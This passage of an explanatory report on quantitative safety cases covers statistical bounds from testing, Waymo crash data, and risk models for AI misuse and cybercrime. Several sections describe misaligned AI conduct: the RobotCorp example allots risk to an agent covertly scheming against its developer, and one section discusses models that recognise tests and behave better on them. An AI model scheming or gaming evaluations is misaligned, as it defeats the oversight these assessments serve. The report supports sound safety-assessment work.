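The shares add up to more than 100% because each is an upper bound. The bounds then combine as follows:

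- Ordinary scenes: 0.973 × 0.0000115 = 1.12 × 10⁻⁵
- Crowded scenes: 0.043 × 0.00206 = 8.86 × 10⁻⁵
- Chance of 14 or more misses in an approach: 9.98 × 10⁻⁵
- Share of frames that end an approach to a stopped vehicle: 2.2 × 10⁻³
- Chance that 14 or more misses cause a crash: 1
- Bound for the pattern: 1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.2 × 10⁻³ = 2.20 × 10⁻⁷

The figure looks tiny because it applies to a single frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, the bound allows about one crash every 125 hours of driving. The true rate could be far lower, since Salay and colleagues assume that every intersection has a stopped vehicle, every approach is as long as possible, and 14 misses always cause a crash. They meant to demonstrate a method and did not claim that this car was safe enough to sell.

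Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound, but the tests do not show that they are more dangerous, since the detector missed a slightly smaller share of vehicles in them. Their upper bound is higher because only 67 crowded frames were tested. With about 600 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the bound for crowded scenes would fall to about 6.7%, and the bound for the whole pattern would fall to less than an eighth of its current value. Dividing a limit can therefore show a developer where more testing would help most.

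The division also lets a small test support a claim about a rare event. Sequences of 14 misses are too rare to count in 1,479 frames, but single misses are common. Salay and colleagues calculate the chance of a sequence from the rate of single misses by assuming that misses are independent, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles. If the detector can't recognise a strange-looking car in one frame, it will probably miss that car in every frame. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 stopped vehicles is so unusual that the detector always misses it. Those vehicles alone would make the chance of 14 or more misses at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound.

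The top-level bound is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ plus the residual, which Salay and colleagues leave as an unknown because they analysed only one pattern. An estimate of the residual would have to cover every other crash the detector could cause, including those involving pedestrians and oncoming cars. Keeping the unknown in the formula is more honest than setting it to zero, but the safety case has no overall numerical bound yet.

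For a case with a full list of patterns, they suggest starting from an American list of situations that lead to crashes. It covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the residual. But the writer would still have to convert that share of crashes into a probability per frame. The list also describes crashes by human drivers, and a detector may fail in ways that people rarely do, such as losing sight of a car because of the way its paint reflects light.

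### RobotCorp's shares

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) divide a limit for an AI system in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In their example, the fictional firm RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write some of the robots' software.

The top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This includes harm at any point in the lifetime of products made using the agent, so an injury in ten years could count against code written this month. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months, it would accept up to about a 1 in 2,500 chance of unacceptable harm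 from each year of the agent's work.

| Source of harm | Part of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any | – | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | Any | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | Any | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes | No human malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | No human malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, through product code | Scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, through other routes | Scheming | No figure |

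Scheming here means that the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with RobotCorp's. The shares add up until scheming's 1 in 40,000 is divided among routes to harm. Harm through product code takes all of it, which leaves nothing for other routes, such as misusing the company's finance systems. Barrett and colleagues write that these allocations "aren't set yet". If the other routes also carried a risk of 1 in 40,000, the total would be 5 in 40,000, or 1 in 8,000, which exceeds the top-level limit. Allocating 1 in 80,000 to product code and 1 in 80,000 to the other routes would keep the total within the limit, but the claims about both would then need stronger evidence.

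The equal splits are simple, but Barrett and colleagues give no reason for assigning half the limit to malice, or equal shares to mistakes and scheming. They also leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases, so three quarters of the limit depends on arguments outside their paper.

Barrett and colleagues admit in their list of open objections that the top-level target has "no derivation of the numeric target and no confidence assessment". This problem is more basic, because even if every branch met its share, RobotCorp would have shown only that the agent meets a number nobody has justified. RobotCorp already has an accepted safety case for software written by people, so it could have started by comparing the agent with its own programmers.

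Another open objection, rated highly severe, is that the argument needs safeguards with no shared way of failing. The case is unfinished, and in the story it supports only a decision about whether to fund more work. It is still useful because its numbers are clear enough for a reader to find the branch where they don't add up.

### Scenarios missing from the list

RobotCorp's first division covers every harm, since each one either involves human malice or doesn't. A writer can always make a complete list this way, but such a list gives little information about what can go wrong within each branch.

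Harms with several causes can also be left out of every branch. RobotCorp assigns each of these harms to the branch for its main cause, but Barrett and colleagues note that they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. If an outsider tricks the agent into making a mistake, the teams writing the safety cases for malice and for mistakes may each assume that the other's case covers it.

Engineers can look for missing scenarios with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They go through a system step by step, using a fixed set of prompts such as "too much", "too late" or "none at all" to ask what would happen at each step. Salay and colleagues recommend a version for computer vision that looks for everything that could interfere with each stage of seeing.

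Another way is to borrow a list from a different field. Barrett and colleagues compared the RobotCorp case with British guidance on employees who betray their organisation. They found that the case did not consider an agent that influences staff, or one that helps an outsider get into the company's systems. These gaps were found after the team had already held a session to look for objections, so a developer shouldn't assume its own experts will think of everything.

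### Sharing out the insulin limit

To list their scenarios, the hospitals start from what should happen: the right patient gets the right dose at the right time. Changing each part in turn gives a wrong dose, a wrong patient, and a late or missing dose, which is most likely when the system is out of service. They divide the limit as follows:

| Scenario | Share, in expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
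| Wrong dose | 0.02 |
| Wrong patient | 0.01 |
| Outage | 0.005 |
| Unlisted scenarios | 0.015 |
| Total | 0.05 |

The existing bounds on the software's errors and the nurses' misses become the targets for wrong doses. Together they give a bound equal to this scenario's share of the limit, so there is no room for nurses to miss more errors.

The hospitals may move shares between listed scenarios as long as the total stays at 0.05. Taking from the unlisted share needs more care. Suppose nurses turn out to miss 1 dangerous proposal in 12. The bound for wrong doses rises to about 0.033, and the three listed scenarios add up to about 0.048 if the other two use their full shares. The total then stays under 0.05 only if scenarios nobody has thought of add less than 0.002 expected deaths a year.

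The hospitals also need evidence that the unlisted risk is no higher than the 0.015 they set aside for it, for example from old incident reports. If they check 200 deaths and near misses involving insulin and find their list would have covered all but two, they have some reason to think the gaps are small, although new software may fail in new ways. The share covers only missing scenarios, so they need a separate allowance for the chance that their argument about the listed ones is wrong.

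Suppose that after six months a patient gets the right dose at the right time, then misses lunch because of a scan and collapses. The hospitals add this scenario to the list and give it a share of 0.005. They could take that from the unlisted share, reducing it from 0.015 to 0.01, but the discovery is a reason to suspect that the list has other gaps. If the evidence now supports a bound of 0.005 for wrong patients, the hospitals can take the 0.005 from that scenario's share instead and leave the unlisted share unchanged.

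## Bounding a probability from tests and operation

The hospitals can directly test one of their targets, which is that at most 1 in 10,000 of the software's proposals is dangerous. Before switching the system on, they give it real patients' records, ask experts to judge each dose it proposes, and count the dangerous ones. If there are none, the hospitals derive an upper bound by calculating how likely that result would be if exactly 1 in 10,000 proposals were dangerous.

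If each proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and the proposals are independent, the chance that n of them are all safe is 0.9999^n. That is 37% for 10,000 proposals, 14% for 20,000 and 5% for about 30,000. Software with a higher chance of making dangerous proposals would be even less likely to make 30,000 safe ones in a row. Such a run therefore supports the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% statistical confidence.

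The same reasoning works for any small failure probability p:

- Chance of n tests without a failure: (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn)
- This falls to 5% when pn is about 3
- Tests needed to support a bound of p: about 3/p
- Bound after n tests without a failure: about 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the lift that passed 500 trials a bound of 3/500, or about 1 in 170.

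The hospitals need more than 95% confidence in this bound, because their 5% allowance for error has to cover three bounds. Splitting the allowance equally means 98.33% confidence in each, which raises the 3 to 4.09 and the number of tests needed to about 41,000. They could collect that many in eleven weeks by letting the software propose doses in the background while doctors prescribe as before.

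### When a test fails

A failure doesn't rule out a bound of 1 in 10,000, but it makes the bound more expensive.

| Dangerous proposals found | Tests needed at 95% | Tests needed at 98.33% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 41,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 60,500 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 77,500 |

Good software can fail a strict test by bad luck. If its true rate of dangerous proposals is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target, it has about a one in three chance of producing at least one in 41,000 tests. A plan that allows one failure in 60,500 tests would reject the same software only about one time in eight.

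The hospitals have to choose the plan before they see any results. Suppose they aim for 95% confidence, run 30,000 tests, find one dangerous proposal and decide to continue to 47,000. Software exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass. It passes the first stage 5% of the time and passes on the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%. Each further extension would lower the confidence more.

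If the supplier repairs the fault instead, the hospitals have a different program, so they start counting from zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes this as typical practice for nuclear reactor protection systems.

The hospitals need to show that nurses miss at most 1 error in 20. Software that only just meets its own bound makes 20 dangerous proposals a year, so collecting enough real errors would take years. The hospitals could instead plant wrong doses among the proposals and intercept any that a nurse confirms. They would need 80 planted errors if nurses caught them all, or 119 if nurses missed one. Testing cannot establish the third bound, 0.02 deaths per dangerous dose, because the hospitals would have to deliberately give dangerous doses to about 200 patients, all of whom would have to survive.

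### Limits too low to test

By the rule of three, demonstrating the aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous testing, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) drew the general conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined a popular workaround, having separate teams write two or more versions of the same program.

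Suppose each of two versions of a program has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. Engineers can test that in 300,000 hours per version. If the versions fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem hard, so the failures may coincide more often than that. To show by testing that the pair fails together at most once in a billion hours, the engineers would have to run the pair for 3 billion hours, so using two versions would not spare them the long test.

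Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor with no initial view about the failure rate treats all rates as equally likely, and then sees the system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the assessor would need to have seen 99,000 hours without failure.

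Limits on catastrophes take even longer to support in this way. Buhl and colleagues give the example of limiting frontier AI to a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Supporting that limit would take 30 million years of operation. Running more copies of the model would not shorten this, because the yearly limit covers all the copies together, so doubling their number halves the risk each may carry.

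Counting a more common event instead can be misleading. Companies that test driverless cars with a human on board record disengagements, in which the human takes over, and these have become rarer as the software has improved. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating this trend as evidence of safety. As the software improves, the human may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when necessary. A company could also reduce disengagements by discouraging its drivers from intervening.

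Testing works well for looser limits. If a farm vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, testing requires about 3,000 miles without a failure, which one vehicle can cover in a few months.

### RAND's 275 million miles and Waymo's record

Deaths on the road fall between these extremes. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they were no worse. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance, driving around the clock.

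Ten years after RAND published that figure, Waymo has nearly covered the distance, which had seemed too great for anyone to prove driverless cars safe by driving them. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash its vehicles were involved in, whoever was at fault. The upper bounds in the table are calculated from Waymo's figures at 95% confidence, and all rates are per million miles.

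| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Upper bound | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

For all three outcomes, the upper bound is far below the human rate. The evidence is strong even for serious injuries, where the bound rests on only about three crashes, because human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

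With one death in 271.3 million miles, the bound for deaths alone is 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. If nobody had died, it would be 1.10, almost exactly RAND's target. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report on federal crash records, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Its records cover only June 2025 to May 2026, so the full count of deaths may be higher.

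The company could argue that its car did not cause this death, and a claim limited to deaths caused by the system might exclude it. The company would have to word the claim that way in advance and use a human benchmark that excludes similar deaths. Waymo does not claim a result for deaths, which it groups with serious injuries. It says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference.

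A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so Waymo compares itself with the second figure. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly twice as dangerous if it were compared with the first.

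A bound weakens quickly when the record is split by city. Three of Waymo's five cities have had no crash with a serious injury or death. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for each of them, but their bounds, again at 95% confidence and per million miles, differ.

| City | Million miles | Upper bound | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

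The Atlanta record is perfect, but it is too short to show that the taxis there are safer than people.

Most of this evidence comes from Waymo itself, although it publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied about 50 million of the miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. For crashes that people would normally report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for other driverless companies because they don't have to disclose their mileage, and a crash count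 without mileage can't support a bound.

### Using what the assessor knew before the tests

Under the rule of three, a carefully engineered car and a carelessly built one get the same bound if both have driven the same distance without a death. Bayesian inference can take the engineering into account. The assessor starts with a prior, meaning their beliefs about the failure rate before any testing, and updates it with the results.

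A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough to specify one, so assessors often pick a mathematically convenient curve. The choice would hardly matter if there were many failures to learn from, but when there are none, the answer may depend mainly on the curve.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. The paper's main example has three steps.

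1. **Partial prior knowledge.** Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers. The assessor has no view on how far below the goal the rate might be, or how far above it if the car misses the goal.
2. **The worst prior that fits.** The claim to support is that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Among the cars that meet the goal, one exactly at the goal is least likely to finish the test without a death, so the method puts the whole 90% there. Among the cars that are worse than people, one that is only just worse is most likely to finish without a death, so the other 10% goes there.
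3. **The resulting confidence.** Suppose the car then drives 69 million miles without a death. A car at the goal does this with probability 0.992, and a car just worse than people with probability 0.470.

The last step is then ordinary Bayesian updating:

- Meets the goal and has no deaths: 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893
- Worse than people and has no deaths: 0.1 × 0.470 = 0.047
- Confidence that it is at least as safe as people: 0.893 ÷ (0.893 + 0.047) = 95%

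Any other prior that fits the assessor's 90% gives at least this much confidence. The car therefore needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

The reduction in miles comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence in the goal. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no miles, so a reviewer has good reason to spend more time on the prior than on the mileage.

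Zhao and colleagues suggest where such confidence might come from. A driverless car may have a separate, fairly simple safety system that stops it when the main software fails. Engineers can verify a simple system by established methods, and they can check what fraction of earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures could add to the confidence. The approach is sensible, but the 90% in the example is an illustration. Few people could honestly claim to be 90% sure that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers before it has driven on a public road.

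With this method, the assessor also cannot support a bound below the engineering goal, however far the car drives without a death, because the prior does not distinguish a car that exactly meets the goal from a better one.

After one death, the worst prior puts the 90% on cars that have only one death in a million billion miles, the best case that Zhao and colleagues assume. The death is then strong evidence that the car is not one of them. By Zhao's formula, the distance needed to show that the car is at least as safe as people rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The rule of three, extended to one failure, gives 435 million. The larger figure depends heavily on the assumed best case, so an assessor who can justify a less extreme one would need fewer miles.

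The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is generally different from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the worst-case prior from one question for another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### What the tests must have in common with real use

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish the doubt that a statistical method measures from doubt about the method's assumptions, such as whether the tests covered enough. Running more tests reduces the first kind but may not reduce the second at all, so 400 relevant tests can be more useful than 41,000 irrelevant ones.

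**Representative conditions.** The tests have to contain each kind of case as often as real use does. Suppose 5% of the hospitals' patients have kidney failure, which makes insulin last longer in the body, but only 1% of the test records come from such patients. The 41,000 tests then include 410 of them. Even with no failures, 410 tests support a bound of only about 1 in 100 for this group:

5% of proposals × 1 in 100 = 5 dangerous proposals in 10,000

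This is five times the target, and it comes from one group of patients. The hospitals could fix it by testing more records from people with kidney failure.

Waymo's figures have similar gaps. They cover surface streets but not freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a comparison, and its cities get no appreciable snow. The bounds in the tables don't cover driving on freeways or in snow.

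Moving to a new city raises the same problem, even for a company that is fairly sure the new roads are no harder. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim there. If the company is 99% confident that the car is no less safe in the second city, it still needs about 19 million miles there without a death. If it is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the first city required, because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the first city.

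**Correct detection.** A test may appear to pass because nobody noticed the failure. If the experts who judge the insulin doses recognise only 80% of the dangerous ones, the hospitals need about 51,000 tests instead of 41,000, and they also need evidence for the 80% figure.

Failures missing from either side's count can skew a comparison. An estimated 32% of injury crashes in the US are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. This makes its own rate about 82% lower than the human rate, rather than 74%. IIHS instead examined 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs.

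**Independent tests.** The 41,000 insulin proposals might come from 400 patients with about 100 proposals each. If the dangerous errors come from something that stays the same for each patient, such as a wrong weight in the record, the hospitals have run only about 400 independent tests. Those tests support a bound of about 1 in 100 on the share of patients whose doses go wrong, which is a hundred times weaker than the bound from treating all 41,000 proposals as independent.

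Even a small suspicion that tests are correlated can make a bound much weaker. Salako and Zhao model tests in which one failure makes another more likely. In one of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests, and an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent gets a bound of about 1 in 21,000 at 99% confidence. An assessor who gives a 0.35% chance to the tests being positively correlated gets a bound of 1 in 10.

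The bound collapses because the method assumes the worst kind of correlation, in which the result of the first test determines all the others. Software that fails 1 time in 10 would then have a 90% chance of passing all 100,000 tests. The results would not distinguish it from excellent software, and neither would another 100,000 tests. Salako and Zhao even find that a long enough run without failures eventually lowers the assessor's confidence. Such a run would be unlikely even for software that meets its goal, so the assessor starts to suspect that the tests are all easy or that the checker is broken.

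This problem can be avoided in two cases. If the software is simple enough that it may have no faults at all, as with some reactor protection systems, a perfect run of any length is unsurprising and confidence keeps rising. A few failures can also help, because isolated failures among many successes show that the first test's result did not determine the rest. If neither case applies, the writer needs separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations, for example from feeding the checker known failures to see whether it catches them.

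The bounds assume an unchanged system, but Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software releases. Waymo says that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for each comparison. The bounds therefore describe the fleet's history, and the current release could be better or worse.

### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars met the limits during tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test 30,000 times without learning anything about the cars' emissions in normal driving.

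An AI model could produce the same pattern without anyone programming it to. Test prompts often differ from real requests, for example by being tidier or describing implausible situations. A model that has learned to tell them apart may behave better on prompts it classifies as tests. This is the extreme case of correlated tests, because a single cause makes the model pass them all.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 tests without a failure and finds that the model recognised 90% of them as tests. If the developer discards those, 3,000 remain, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Even this bound may be too low. A request for help with a weapon is more likely to look like a test than a request for a recipe is, so the remaining 3,000 may be mostly harmless requests. The developer would also have to trust its method for identifying which tests the model recognised.

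A better approach is to test the model in ordinary use. The developer can check the model's answers to a random sample of real requests, with suitable protection for users' privacy. Because the tests are real requests, the model cannot behave differently when it is being tested. This works only after release or in a limited trial, and only for harms that the developer can tolerate. To learn how a model would behave with access to a power station, the developer still has to build a convincing imitation of one.

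### Outputs too rare to see in testing

A developer might test a language model on 10,000 prompts and then release it to users who send a billion. If no test produces a dangerous answer, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 300,000 dangerous answers among the billion.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from each prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a safe answer in testing may later produce a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability, however small, that each prompt produces the dangerous behaviour. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add prompts, and extend the trend to the number of prompts expected after release.

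Here is an invented example:

| Prompts | Highest probability of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |

The number of zeros halves at each step, and the forecast assumes that this continues. A developer who had asked each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. With the forecast, the developer can expect that, among a million prompts, one will produce a dangerous answer in one of every ten attempts.

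Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they were based on. The forecast behaviours included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. Forecasting improves on counting failures because the developer gets a warning before the first failure.

The forecast is still an estimate, and a safety case needs an upper bound. To get closer to one, a developer could make forecasts from small samples of prompts, raise each by a safety margin, and check how often results from larger samples exceed the raised forecasts. If 59 independent forecasts all hold, the rule of three supports a bound of about 5% on the share that fail, at 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to forecasts of the same kind. A trend measured up to a million prompts may change by a billion, and nobody can check that in advance.

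In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that very small models would produce outputs too rare to find by random sampling. Their more successful method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects for testing them more often than they occur. For instance, if patients with kidney failure made up 5% of the hospitals' patients but half of the tests, the hospitals would count each failure in that group as a tenth of a failure. The method can greatly reduce the number of tests needed, but if the search misses a whole type of dangerous input, the estimate will be too low and may give no sign of the error.

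Both methods assume that the developer knows roughly what users will send. This assumption can fail because people who want a dangerous answer keep rewording a request until one version works, and then they may publish it. A prompt that would have turned up once in a billion requests can then arrive thousands of times the next day.

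## Bounding harm with models and expert judgement

A developer can test how often its AI model gives a dangerous answer, but tests can't measure how many people will want that answer to hurt somebody, or how many of them would succeed. Both numbers depend on human choices, and for the worst harms there are no past cases to count. The writer of a safety case therefore has to derive the bound from a risk model, a formula that combines quantities people can estimate separately.

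Most risk models for deliberate harm use the same chain:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose fraudsters make 1 million calls a year to a bank's customers, 1 call in 1,000 succeeds, and each success costs a customer $10,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If an AI model doubles both the number of calls and the share that succeed, the loss rises to $40 million, so the AI adds $30 million. The bank could check the number of calls, the success rate and the loss per success against its own records, but for an attack that nobody has ever carried out, all three would be matters of judgement.

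### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, apply the chain to an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore argues that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, measured in a unit such as deaths a year. One version of the claim is that the assistant does not "pose" risk above the threshold, and another is that it does not "increase" risk above it. The calculation supports only the second version, because it estimates the risk the assistant adds.

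A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts once the novice has spent more than two weeks on it. The inputs come from three places:

- Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts a year, the harm per success, how long people persist before giving up, and their chance of success without AI.
- The same experts use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate the chance of success with its help if it had no safeguards.
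- Paid testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how much time this takes them.

Safeguards lower the risk in this model by taking up attackers' time. In an invented example, attackers spend two hours dealing with safeguards for every hour of useful work, so they progress at a third of the speed. The last three columns give the chance of success.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
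|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9 months | 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

With the safeguards, three months of effort achieve only what one month would achieve without them, and nine months achieve what three would. If there are 20 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, the expected deaths are:

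- No AI: 20 × 1,000 × (30% × 1/20,000 + 10% × 1/2,000) = 1.3 a year
- AI without safeguards: 27.2 a year
- AI with safeguards: 2.6 a year
- Added by the AI with safeguards: 2.6 − 1.3 = 1.3 a year

Clymer and colleagues do the same calculation with smooth curves instead of three rows. Their printed formula for the risk without AI uses the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, apparently by mistake. The same substitution in this example would give 2.6 − 27.2, so the assistant would seem to save about 25 lives a year.

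### What has to be conservative

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation. They admit that some are false but say that all can be made conservative by choosing values that overstate the added risk.

| Assumption | How the result could be too low |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in under two weeks | The assistant makes quick attempts possible |
| The number of attempts is fixed | The assistant encourages more people to try |
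| Attempts are independent | One person succeeds and others copy the method |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It also makes each success more harmful |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They change their plans to suit the safeguards |
| Attackers benefit from only a fixed number of requests a day | Further requests would help them finish sooner |

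The second assumption could easily fail. If the assistant doubles the number of attempts to 40, the risk with it rises to 5.2 deaths a year and the added risk to 3.9. That is three times the calculated figure, even though the safeguards work as well as they did in testing.

A low estimate of the chance of success without AI is conservative, because the calculation subtracts that baseline risk. If novices had no chance without AI, the assistant would add 2.6 deaths a year instead of 1.3.

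The tests need conservative choices too. The testers should be more skilled than the average novice. They should also have strong reasons to try, so Clymer and colleagues would pay them for each success rather than give them shares in the company. The test requests must represent what attackers would ask for, and the tested safeguards must be no stronger than the released ones. The assistant must also behave in the tests as it does with real users.

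Even then, the bound covers only novices using one route to harm. The developer has to rule out other routes separately, and the method doesn't suit attacks that need only a few requests or a few days.

The safety case lists "expert assessment" as the evidence for the six assumptions and for the values in the formula. The developer measures how much time the safeguards add, but experts estimate the number of attempts and the harm per success. Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also warn against compounding cautious estimates, since a developer that always reports an alarming figure is "crying wolf".

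### Expected damage from cybercrime

Cybercrime happens every day, so a model of it can start from data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026), the aim is to express AI companies' different danger thresholds in one unit, expected harm. For each type of attack, the formula is the usual chain:

E[H] = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that each succeeds, and h is the harm per success. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it. They add up these differences and multiply the total by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, less than 1 for one restricted to vetted customers, and possibly more than 1 for one that anyone can download and modify.

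The starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues produced it earlier in 2026 from surveys of British businesses and American individuals, along with security spending figures. Their estimate is about 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024, partly because victims report only some of their losses.

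For a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the calculation gives $67.9 billion of added damage a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the property damage threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. They use the threshold only as a rough reference because it applies to a single incident rather than a whole year. Restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public release to bring the added damage down to $1 billion a year.

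The result rises and falls with the baseline. At $100 billion it would be $13.6 billion, and at $1 trillion it would be $135.8 billion. But this range reflects doubt about the baseline alone. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves, as illustrations:

- how the $500 billion divides among ten types of attack, which they fitted so that the parts add up to the total
- how many attacks AI adds and how often they succeed
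- how much each form of release changes exposure

They had some evidence on capability from a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed a full 32-step attack in 6 of 10 trials. But they acknowledge that this does not directly measure how often real attacks would succeed. They also left out the simulation that would have carried the uncertainty in every input through to the result.

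The $67.9 billion is better read as an estimate with one pessimistic assumption than as an upper bound. Anterola and colleagues call it an upper bound because they count no benefit from defenders using AI. But their baseline is a central estimate, and they say that the number of attacks may be too low if AI systems start launching them at machine speed.

Their main conclusion, that public release of such a model would cause more than $1 billion in harm a year, is better supported. The estimate would have to be 68 times too high to reverse that conclusion. Even if defenders offset all the added damage from common crimes such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain. But showing that a risk is above a limit requires a lower bound, and a safety case needs an upper bound, so this argument couldn't support one.

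Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed trigger for stricter safeguards on results from the simulated network instead. A model would reach the trigger when the lower confidence bound on its rate of complete attacks is above zero. This is meant to prevent a single lucky run from meeting the condition. However, the statistical method they name gives a lower bound above zero after any success, so one lucky run in ten trials would be enough.

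### Why the biological model has no number

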